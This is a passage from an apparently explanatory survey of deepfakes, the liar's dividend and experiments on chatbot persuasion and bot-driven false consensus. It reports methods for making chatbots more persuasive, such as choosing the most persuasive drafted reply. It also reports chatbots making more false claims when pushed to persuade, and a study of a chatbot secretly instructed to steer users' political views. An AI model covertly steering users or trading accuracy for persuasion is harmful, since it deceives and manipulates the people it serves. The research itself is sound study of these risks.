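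The liar's dividend is the benefit a guilty person gets when viewers doubt a real recording because they know fakes exist. In a 2019 law review article, the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron predicted that some people would try to exploit this doubt as the public learned about deepfakes. A denial should not change the mind of a viewer who already knows how common fakes are, because an innocent politician would also call the recording fake. With such viewers, a guilty politician benefits from the fakes other people have made, not from the denial. A denial can still work on viewers who had not considered that the recording might be fake, and experimenters have tested how much politicians gain from it.

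A liar's dividend doesn't require a fake of the person concerned. In late 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of public view for months. Some opponents said he was dead and the military had fabricated the footage. The video was probably genuine, since Bongo later reappeared, but according to Rini the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

Rini expects a series of public disputes like this to make recordings, like paintings, only as reliable as their makers. People have known about Photoshop for decades without any such collapse, but Rini argues that this is because those who doubt a photograph can ask for the video, whereas they have no comparable way to check a video.

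Extra recordings of an event also used to strengthen the evidence for it. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter, and journalists then found two videos of the incident from different angles. If two independent videos each have a likelihood ratio of 10, their combined ratio is 100, which would bring the viewer in the bribery example back to 92 per cent. Once a forger can produce a second angle as easily as the first, two videos may be no better than one, just as ten posts by one author are no better than one post.

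### Trust in the source

Critics reply that people rarely judged recordings by the pictures alone. Harris's earlier paper, *Video on demand*, argues that an audience may reject very realistic footage from a dubious source and accept weak footage from a trusted one. The 53 per cent in the bribery example is an average across all sources. Suppose a newsroom checks its footage and publishes 200 of the 500 genuine videos and ten of the 450 misleading ones. A viewer should then be 95 per cent sure that a video from the newsroom is genuine, and 41 per cent sure of a video from anywhere else.

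*Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* takes this further. On its account, trust in recordings has always been trust in a social practice, with norms about how people make, alter and publish them. History gives the argument some support:

- In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of "spirits" that he made by multiple exposure, a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph any longer.
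- Two years later Eugène Appert illustrated the crimes of the Paris Commune with montages that put real communards' heads on actors' bodies.
- American newspaper photographers altered pictures so routinely that in 1898 an editor could write "Everybody 'fakes'".

Newspaper photographers regained trust largely by committing publicly to accuracy and turning "faker" into an insult. Their profession changed slowly, however, and one New York tabloid was still printing composite pictures of news events in the late 1920s.

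*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* gives other reasons for optimism. Most people who share photographs and videos want to convey what something looked like, and newspapers and scientific journals punish cheats. The paper's argument, made in 2022, also relied on convincing deepfakes being expensive and hard to make. That is much less true now that software can generate video from a typed description.

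It adds that fakes are self-limiting. If milk snakes became too common, predators would ignore stripes and the mimics would lose their protection. Likewise, a forger who wants people to believe a fake video needs them to keep trusting video. But this limit doesn't apply to a propagandist who would be happy for people to trust nothing.

*Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* suggests that sources can check one another by comparing accounts, even without an independent record to settle disputes. That seems right where people trust several sources with different interests, but it is less convincing where each party trusts only its own newsroom, and there Rini's worry still applies. In the bribery example, a viewer's confidence falls from 95 back to 53 per cent if they come to think the newsroom is no more reliable than an anonymous account. Attacking the newsroom's reputation can therefore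 do the same damage as flooding the internet with forged videos.

### Flooding and common knowledge

Rini points out that authoritarian governments can disrupt public debate by persuading people to trust no source, without convincing them of any particular falsehood. Harris describes what researchers call the "firehose of falsehood", a method they associate with Russian propaganda, in which a campaign spreads several incompatible stories at once. This is better suited to making people give up on working out what happened than to making them believe any one story.

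In *Censored* (2018), a book about Chinese internet control, the political scientist Margaret Roberts uses the term "flooding" for a related technique, in which censors bury information instead of removing it. Suppose 50 people post eyewitness accounts of a chemical leak, and a resident reads 20 posts. If there are no other posts, all 20 are eyewitness accounts. If officials leave those accounts up but add 950 cheerful posts about the factory, she will read one eyewitness account on average, and has a better than one in three chance of reading none. Even if she finds one, she still has to decide whether it is real. China's government is known to fabricate posts on a large scale, and researchers have measured the practice.

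Farrell and Schneier (2018) argue in *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* that flooding may threaten democracies more than autocracies. Common knowledge is what everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows. In their account, citizens of a democracy disagree about taxes and the role of government but broadly agree on how candidates are chosen and that votes count, however imperfectly. That agreement lets them accept who has won. An autocrat needs everyone to know who is in charge, but benefits when people are unsure who else opposes the government and which groups might join forces against it. The same confusion can therefore stabilize the government in Russia and destabilize the political system in the United States.

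Common knowledge is fragile because it depends on beliefs about other people. For example, a campaign could convince the losing party's supporters in an election that the winners would never have accepted defeat. Conceding would then look like a favour that the other side would not return, and some supporters might refuse to do it even if most of them trusted the count.

Farrell and Schneier conclude that democracies should first protect public confidence in the institutions that make them work. Their framework helps identify the beliefs most worth attacking, but it can't be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed. Confidence is only worth defending where it is deserved, because a government that asks citizens to trust a dishonest count is itself running a persuasion campaign.

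### When true reports lower trust

Accurate reporting about a campaign can have the same effect as the campaign. If journalists report that forgers are producing bribery videos, a well-informed viewer's confidence should fall from 92 to 53 per cent, and anyone with a genuine video of a bribe will find it harder to persuade people.

The damage is much smaller if the report helps viewers recognise the fakes. Suppose it lets them pick out nine in ten of the 405 new forgeries without rejecting any genuine footage. About 40 then remain, together with the original 45 misleading clips, and viewers can be 85 per cent sure of what is left. A list of fake accounts works similarly, because readers can ignore those accounts and have less reason to doubt the others.

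Readers can also overreact when a report leaves out the scale of a campaign. Suppose an operator runs 20 of the 10,000 accounts on a forum, and a news story reveals that a foreign government is active there without giving the number. If readers guess that a quarter of the accounts are fake, 9,980 honest people lose credibility because of 20 accounts. For an operator who wants to spread distrust, this is a better result than the posts could have achieved alone, and the press has supplied the audience for free. Such an operator may make little effort to hide, or may exaggerate the operation after investigators expose it. Exposure more clearly hurts an operator who wanted to win an argument, since opponents can now point to the hidden sponsor.

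Lower trust is justified if it matches how likely a convincing fake of that kind really is. People lose too much trust when they read so much about deepfakes that they apply a likelihood ratio of 10 while the true ratio is still 100. They will then be 53 per cent sure of videos that are right 92 per cent of the time. Someone who refuses to believe any video avoids 45 mistakes but misses 500 real bribes. Similarly, in trials, some warnings about misinformation have also made people doubt true stories.

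Blanket doubt can reduce discernment, the gap between belief in true stories and belief in false ones, even though it makes people harder to fool. Suppose a group believes 80 per cent of true stories and 30 per cent of false ones, a gap of 50 points. If a frightening campaign about fake news halves both figures, the group believes 40 per cent of true stories and 15 per cent of false ones, and the gap shrinks to 25 points.

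How much doubt is sensible also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* observes that if most fakes were funny cat videos, people could reasonably keep trusting video even when fakes outnumbered genuine clips, because a false belief about a cat does little harm. A court deciding whether to imprison someone should demand far more than 53 per cent confidence.

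People may also doubt selectively. Rini expects disputes over recordings to divide the public along party lines. A voter might think there is a 10 per cent chance that an opponent took a bribe, and the same chance that an ally did, then see equally good footage of each. If the voter uses a likelihood ratio of 100 for videos of opponents and 10 for videos of allies, they will be 92 per cent sure that the opponent took a bribe and 53 per cent sure that the ally did. Either ratio might be reasonable, depending on how common fakes are, but if forgers target both parties equally, the voter has no good reason to use both.

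## Experiments on how far a message or a chatbot changes one person's mind

The models described so far start from an assumption about how readers respond to what they see. Experimenters measure that response by randomly assigning people to a persuasive message or conversation, or to something neutral, and comparing their opinions afterwards. Most of the experiments below record opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, and the effects are average shifts in points.

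### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported the largest of these experiments in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). They had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 AI models, which had instructions to persuade the participant of a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. Across all the set-ups, a conversation moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group.

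Conversations with a chatbot persuaded people more than written messages did. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 3.6 points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but their smaller studies could more easily have missed a gap of that size. When the *Science* team contacted participants again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

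The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions to find out how much each would help a campaigner. Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training adding about 1.6 points. Later training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size but released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

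They also trained models specifically to persuade. In the method that worked, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would shift the listener most. The second model had learned to make these predictions from more than 56,000 conversations. This method added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open models achieved without it, but only about 0.6 points to commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar to leave much choice. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations made no detectable difference. With the reply-picking method, a small open model of the kind that can run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a campaigner may not need access to the most advanced systems.

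Instructions mattered about as much as the reply-picking did. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (doorstep conversation that relies on listening and personal stories) did worse than the plain instruction, though both have a good reputation among campaigners. They may work better for human persuaders than for machines.

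Personalisation, by contrast, added little. Much of the public worry about persuasion has been about this kind of targeting since the consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed to have tailored political advertisements to individual voters in 2016. In the *Science* experiment, some models knew a participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and others had also been trained on details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no version added more than one point. This is consistent with *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), which found no statistically detectable advantage for messages that GPT-4 had tailored to the reader. The gain is probably real, but so small that detecting it takes tens of thousands of participants.

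### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in density explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental set-ups, and 75 per cent among models that commercial developers had trained. These percentages apply to differences between set-ups, not to how much of any one person's change of mind came from facts.

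The researchers then checked the claims, all 466,769 of them, using an AI model with web search whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 per cent were accurate. But accuracy fell in the set-ups that persuaded best:

- When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.
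- That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 13 percentage points lower.
- Picking the most persuasive of several replies cost the open models about two percentage points of accuracy.

The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the best model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.1 points. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation and get 30 per cent of them wrong, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 per cent for the average set-up. A person would therefore hear about seven false claims instead of one, but also about 16 true ones instead of five. Whether they end up better informed depends on which claims they remember, which the experiment did not measure.

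The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all the set-ups, the number of false claims didn't predict persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. David Rand, who co-wrote the paper, suspects that a model pushed to produce ever more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). If so, a model with more facts to draw on, or one that checked its claims, could persuade just as well without losing accuracy. But false claims carried no penalty in the experiment, so campaigners had no reason to pay for checking.

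### Voters in three elections

A companion study in *Nature* tested chatbots on the choice between candidates in real elections. Two months before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers instructed it to be polite and stick to facts, and participants knew it would try to persuade them. By Waldron's account, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the effect of television-style advertisements in experiments during the two previous elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. (Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, drawing on a co-author, puts this second figure at 2.3.)

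The effects were larger elsewhere. Chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points among 1,530 Canadians in the week before the 2025 federal election and 2,118 Poles in the two weeks before their presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the researchers also found double-digit shifts on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Familiarity may explain the pattern, since research on campaigns suggests that people move most when they learn about candidates they know little about, and most Americans already knew a lot about Trump by late 2024. About a third of the American effect remained a month later.

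In some versions of the experiment, the researchers barred the chatbot from citing facts, and its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 per cent in Poland. This is stronger evidence than the correlation in the *Science* paper that facts are what persuades people, because the researchers controlled whether the chatbot could cite them. However, a chatbot that cannot cite facts may argue worse in other ways too. The persuasive power of facts may also help explain why conversations with chatbots can reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

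Most of the claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more false ones, despite instructions to be factual. Vargiu and Nai infer that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what the models "know". A campaign could therefore spread misinformation unintentionally by using a chatbot that has poor information about the campaign's side of the question.

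### AI against trained human persuaders

These experiments compared chatbots with advertisements or with no persuasion at all. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with skilled human persuaders. Its 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations without knowing whether their partner was a person or a machine. The AI models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, had instructions to provide information, as in the most successful set-up from the *Science* experiment.

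The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion on British policy questions, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved it. The coached debaters' figures come from a separate comparison.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random crowd workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | Best tenth of 1,154 entrants, with prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
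| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in major international contests, with about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters | Two more four-hour sessions with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more claims, but showed no statistically detectable gain in persuasiveness.

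Speed explained the AI's lead. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. The researchers therefore ran a version of the AI that waited about as long as a debater and wrote about as much. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated gap of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7. This version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

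At human speed, the AI was as persuasive as very good human debaters, but no better. Its advantage depends on being able to send 300 words at a time to someone who will read them. It might be smaller in a phone call or on a doorstep, which the researchers did not test. The human persuaders also could not paste in prepared text, as real campaign workers often would. Everyone was talking to a stranger, so the results don't show that a chatbot would be more persuasive than a friend or family doctor.

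Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt that the partner had lied. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend mainly on those who build and deploy the systems. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, which further suggests that persuasiveness need not come at the expense of truth.

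The final experiment tested whether people would give money. Eighteen canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6. After the conversation, participants chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Only £1 was at stake, and the canvassers had to type although their experience was in speaking, but the experiment shows that the effect extends beyond survey answers.

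Most of the change wore off. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

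### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues on the quiet

In all of these experiments, the researchers paid people to have a conversation about a political question. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) examines what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and its owner has secretly instructed it to promote a view.

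They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters by email in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks so that they would come to know and trust it. The researchers then assigned 3,160 of them at random to three groups for the next eight weeks:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone.
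- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- 632 people also used the unmodified chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it should have been an easy case. Few Americans have firm opinions on it, and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money or automation. The chatbot had hidden instructions to add a sentence or two about basic income only when it fitted, and at most once per conversation. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

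Basic income came up less often than expected. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and economic topics to the home page's suggestions, and the share rose to 60 per cent by the end. Members of the covert group averaged about 65 conversations each, about two of which touched on basic income.

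Eight weeks of the covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 SD in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. The researchers estimated that if one survey question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, had been a vote, the covert campaign would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The covert effect showed no sign of growing across the weekly surveys.

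People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they did not use it any less during the study. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company faces a dilemma, because a chatbot that raised politics more often or argued harder would persuade more people but would also be easier to detect.

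### Why one conversation outweighed eight weeks

The two kinds of result are compatible. The open conversation shifted people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, about an eighth of its length, which is close to the ten or so points in the other experiments. The results therefore differed because of the material participants received, not because Velez and colleagues' participants were unusually stubborn.

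The rarity of conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side explains only part of the covert group's small shift. Being in that group raised the share of people who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. If those people had moved as far as people did after the open conversation (0.36 SD), the group's average would have shifted by 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD, about five times the observed shift. The estimated effect on people who had such a conversation was only 0.068 SD.

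The covert conversations had a smaller effect than the open one partly because their message was weaker. A typical covert conversation contained about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one, and participants were usually thinking about something else. Delay probably also reduced the effect, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, while a covert remark might have been weeks old. Among people whose conversations gave an opening to bring up basic income in the last 24 hours of the study, the estimated effect of a covert conversation was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. However, people who happened to raise economics that day may differ from others in ways that also affect the estimate.

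A smaller test during the first four weeks supports the same conclusion. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to present social media either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. Subtle instructions can evidently have a moderate effect when someone makes sure that the subject comes up and the conversation stays on it.

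Experiments with paid conversations measure how persuasive a chatbot is in a sustained conversation, but people seldom have such conversations in ordinary life. Only about 0.7 per cent of the conversations on Velez and colleagues' platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections, even though the study ran until a few weeks before the vote. Velez and colleagues cite a similar figure from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Its analysis of 250,000 American conversations in late September 2026 found that about 0.5 per cent concerned elections or voting and 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. Hackenburg and colleagues had named the rarity of such conversations as perhaps the main obstacle to using their findings in the real world. Limited reach was also a weakness of the Russian Twitter campaign of 2016.

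The covert effect of about one point should not be treated as zero. It is about as large as the effect of a campaign advertisement on how voters rate a candidate, and a hidden instruction reaches every user of a chatbot at almost no cost. If a third of an electorate used the same chatbot, a one-point shift among those users would move the overall result by a third of a point, which would matter only in a very close race. The experiment was also too small to estimate the effect precisely, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between a 1.6-point shift away from the intended direction and a 3.7-point shift toward it.

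The obstacle could also shrink, because political campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters who did not ask for them. Some voters will ignore the messages, but for those who reply, the larger figures from the paid experiments may be a better guide to how much they are persuaded.

### What the field experiment cannot show

Velez and colleagues tested one policy on which opinions are loosely held, and measured support for it rather than belief in particular facts. They expect smaller effects on polarised issues, which seems likely for abortion or immigration. It is less clear whether effects would also be smaller on subjects where people have no view at all, such as a local ballot measure or a rumour about a bank.

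Its time limits are just as important. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so they can't say whether that effect faded or how much of the 0.36 SD shift from the open conversation lasted. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years people may spend using one assistant.

Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions. A determined company could also train the chatbot to persuade, as the *Science* team did, or feed it slanted sources, methods they think could have larger effects. On the other hand, they paid people to keep talking and added features that steered them towards economics, so ordinary users would probably have seen the arguments even less often. Participants had agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasive information, which may have put them on their guard.

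Finally, the study concerns one assistant that answers when a user writes to it. A social media feed full of invented people reaches users who never asked a question, and it relies more on apparent agreement than on argument. A small effect from a covert chatbot is therefore weak evidence about the effect of false consensus.

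## Experiments on false consensus and on induced distrust

The chatbot experiments measured how much an argument changes its reader's views. An operator who fakes public agreement wants to change what people think others believe, and a politician who calls a genuine report fake wants to change what people accept as evidence. Researchers have tested both tactics, mostly in short sessions with strangers.

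### Seeing other people's answers

Even an honest group can mislead itself when its members see one another's answers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12, each alone at a computer, and answered every question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average answer on two of the questions, everybody's answers on two others, and nothing on the remaining two. They earned money for accuracy in every round, so they had no financial reason to conform.

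Individual first guesses were often far off, but their average was reasonable. The true number of murders was 198, and the geometric mean of the guesses, an average that gives less weight to very large values, was 174. When students saw other people's answers, their estimates became more similar, but the group's average barely improved. Their confidence also rose more than it did on questions where they saw no one else's answers.

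This doesn't mean that the students became worse at guessing. Suppose the true answer is 200 and four people guess 100, 140, 180 and 260, which average 170. After seeing one another's answers, they guess 160, 165, 175 and 180, which also average 170. The typical error falls from about 66 to about 31, and most of them are closer to the truth. But the first four guesses lay on both sides of the truth and were spread widely enough to show an observer that the answer was uncertain. The second four are close together and all fall below it. An official who consulted these people as advisers would be much more confident after they had conferred, even though their average would be no more accurate.

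In terms of the effective-number formula, the students' errors had become correlated. This doesn't always make a group less accurate. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of social influence on accuracy depends on the combination of how centralised the network is and how people's first estimates are distributed.

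A few students in the Zurich experiment showed by accident how a persuasion campaign might work. They typed in absurdly large numbers for fun, some of them to see how much the displayed average would rise, and the researchers deleted those answers. In a group of 12, one answer that is 1,200 too high raises the average that everyone sees by 100. The experiment measured beliefs over five rounds of guessing, so it can't show how long a converged estimate would last.

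### Stubborn bots in a voting game

Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues, in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (*Nature*, 2019), tested what happens when someone distorts people's view of how others will vote. They recruited 2,520 people online to play a four-minute game in groups of 24, split evenly between a yellow party and a purple one. Players could change their intended vote at any time, and each saw a running poll of some of the other players. In the basic version, the poll covered three players from each party.

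A party won if it ended with more than 60 per cent of the vote. Players earned four times as much if their own party won as they did if the other party won, and nothing if neither won. To win, a party therefore needed at least three players from the other side to vote for it, and players had a reason to switch if they thought their own side was losing.

Stewart and colleagues found that they could tilt the vote by changing who saw whom, even when every player appeared in the same number of polls. Suppose each of the 24 players sees a poll of six others, and each party's members fill 72 of the 144 places. If 18 of the polls each contained four yellow members and two purple ones, the other six polls would be entirely purple. Yellow would lead in three quarters of the polls, because half of purple's places would be concentrated in the other six. They call this information gerrymandering, after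 the practice of drawing voting districts to favour one party.

Bots can produce the same tilt. In some games, the researchers replaced six players with bots that announced a vote for their own party whatever the polls showed, and placed them where they would help one side. The table gives the average vote share of the favoured party (or of yellow, where the set-up favoured neither) and the share of games in which either party won.

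| Set-up | Vote share | Games with a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls | 48% | 55% |
| Polls arranged to favour one party | 57% | 45% |
| Six bots placed to favour one party | 53% | 18% |
| Both parties see mostly their own side | 51% | 15% |
| Bots on both sides | 50% | 0% |

One-sided bots moved the vote by about three points from an even split, which is less than one vote in a group of 24. The shift was statistically detectable, but the favoured party did not win significantly more often than its opponent. The bots had a larger effect on deadlock (last column), because a group needs some members to give way before anyone can win, and bots never do. They would therefore be more useful to an operator who wants to keep a community deadlocked than to one who wants a particular result.

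"A few bots" also understates their share, because six bots made up a quarter of the players. When Stewart and colleagues simulated much larger networks using the behaviour they had observed, gerrymandering could let a party half the size of its rival win most of the votes. In data on online political discussion before the American elections of 2004, 2010 and 2016, they found imbalances as large as those that shifted votes by more than ten points in the model and experiments. Such imbalances can arise unplanned, and they favoured Republicans in the first two datasets and Democrats in the third. It is unknown whether they changed any real votes. Real voters also have convictions, whereas these players had only a colour and a small payment. The experiment recorded their behaviour for four minutes but not their beliefs.

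### A simulated liar who attracts attention

The manipulator in *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (Kainz, Sulik and colleagues, 2026) follows a strategy, whereas the bots in the voting game only repeated a vote. The study had no human participants. It simulated 50 software agents that gossip about one another's honesty and update their opinions by a version of Bayes' rule. The manipulator always lies. It praises itself to groups of well-regarded agents, and in private it flatters agents it thinks are dishonest, who tend to speak well of it in return. Any agent that lies has a 10 per cent chance of giving itself away, as a person might by blushing, so the others get some evidence against the manipulator.

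Ordinary agents prefer to talk to, and about, agents they already know well. The researchers ran 100 simulations of 300 rounds for each set-up. In networks where most contacts fall within small circles and a few link the circles together, as in many human societies, the liar often finished with a reputation for honesty above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. An equally dishonest agent without the liar's strategy typically ended near 0.4. The group seemed united in its support for the liar, but individual agents kept changing their minds whenever they noticed a giveaway.

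When the other agents chose their topics at random, the liar's reputation fell to about 0.1, although the liar remained just as central in the network. The agents spent more time discussing one another and so learned whose praise to discount. In the same kind of network, the liar's reputation also fell when only a quarter of the agents chose topics at random, and those agents benefited most.

Kainz and colleagues suggest that people could protect themselves by following a wider range of topics, which is easier than working out which sources to trust. They leave it to others to find out whether people can do this. The rule works against an agent that attracts a lot of attention, but it did not expose an equally dishonest agent that kept quiet, because most other agents never learned much about it.

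### AI agents and bots among real people

People go along with a majority for at least two reasons. They may assume that the others know something (informational conformity), or they may want to fit in (normative conformity). *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* relies heavily on the second. According to the review of earlier work in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), researchers disagree about whether AI agents can produce either kind. In one study, several AI personas that shared a participant's social identity could encourage people to donate. In another, people treated the AI as a search tool and did not take agreement among several agents as a sign of reliability, but the study asked about social issues with no correct answer, so participants had less reason to care about accuracy.

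In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents communicated in pairs over 40 rounds, and the researchers varied the proportion of agents in each group. Participants were less willing to adopt an expression from a partner they judged to be an AI. This penalty shrank in groups with a high proportion of agents, which is worrying if someone can fill a forum with them. Because of the penalty, experiments that openly label their AI agents may underestimate the influence of a large number of disguised ones.

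The same method can improve a group's beliefs. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants rated the truth of a statement on a subject such as immigration or inflation, saw three other ratings with explanations, then rated the statement again. For some participants, one of the three ratings came from a bot that always gave the correct answer and tailored its explanation to the reader. The bot could make the network's beliefs more accurate. An operator could presumably build a similar bot that gives wrong answers, although it might be less persuasive if the other two people knew the right ones.

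Evidence from real platforms is scarcer. For *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) studied users of the discussion site Reddit between April 2025 and January 2026. They selected 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users in 12 general-interest communities. They gave most of these users an award, a badge that cost the researchers a dollar, from either an account that looked human or one openly identified as a bot. A short accompanying message praised the user's logic, empathy or morals, or explained that the post had won a lottery. A control group received nothing.

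The researchers then compared what users posted in the 12 hours after the award with what they had posted before. Awards did not make people post more. Users who won a bot's lottery posted less than the control group, and in a more negative tone. Users praised for their morals by an apparent human later received more votes on their posts. The researchers did not correct these results for multiple comparisons, and they say the second result would disappear with that correction. The clearest difference was that people were much more likely to send a private reply to the apparent human than to the bot.

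This experiment tested a friendly gesture by a single account. It did not measure opinions or create the appearance of a majority, so it provides little direct evidence about false consensus. The results suggest that low-effort automated signals have limited influence on what people do, and that an operator who wants a conversation has good reason to pose as a person. Oda and colleagues expect manipulators to move towards simulating deeper human contact.

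### Repetition

Repetition also helps an operator with many accounts, even without the appearance of agreement. People rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* pools 182 studies, published between 1977 and 2025, with 31,184 participants. The average increase is 0.37 SD after correction for small studies' tendency to report large effects, with a plausible range from 0.30 to 0.44. This moves the average rating from the 50th to about the 64th percentile.

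That effect of repetition is almost exactly the size of the shift from one open conversation with a chatbot in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, but the studies measured different things. Most studies of repetition use trivia, and agreeing that a half-remembered fact sounds right is a smaller step than changing one's mind about a policy. The effect also varies a great deal between studies, depending partly on the type of statement and on what participants were doing when they first saw it.

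Repeating a statement can make people more likely to believe it, even after the experimental session ends. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite evidence that the effect appears after a month, and that it occurs for claims that are highly implausible or contradict what people already know. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions. Repetition also makes true statements more believable, so an honest health agency can use it too.

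### Politicians who call true scandals fake

The experiments on distrust mostly concern the liar's dividend. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some watched a video of the remark and others read a transcript.

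In the main comparison, one group of participants then saw no response from the politician. A second group read a supposed response that emphasized how hard it has become to know what is true, and a third read one that blamed political opponents. Both responses called the story false. The researchers asked whether participants would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician, and combined the answers.

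Among people who had only read about the scandal, the statement about uncertainty raised support by 0.17 SD and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21 SD. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a denial. The attack on opponents worked best with the politician's own party (0.28 SD) but also raised support among supporters of the other party (0.17 SD). Most supporters of the other party probably remained opposed, since on average they went from strongly disagreeing that they would support the politician to disagreeing.

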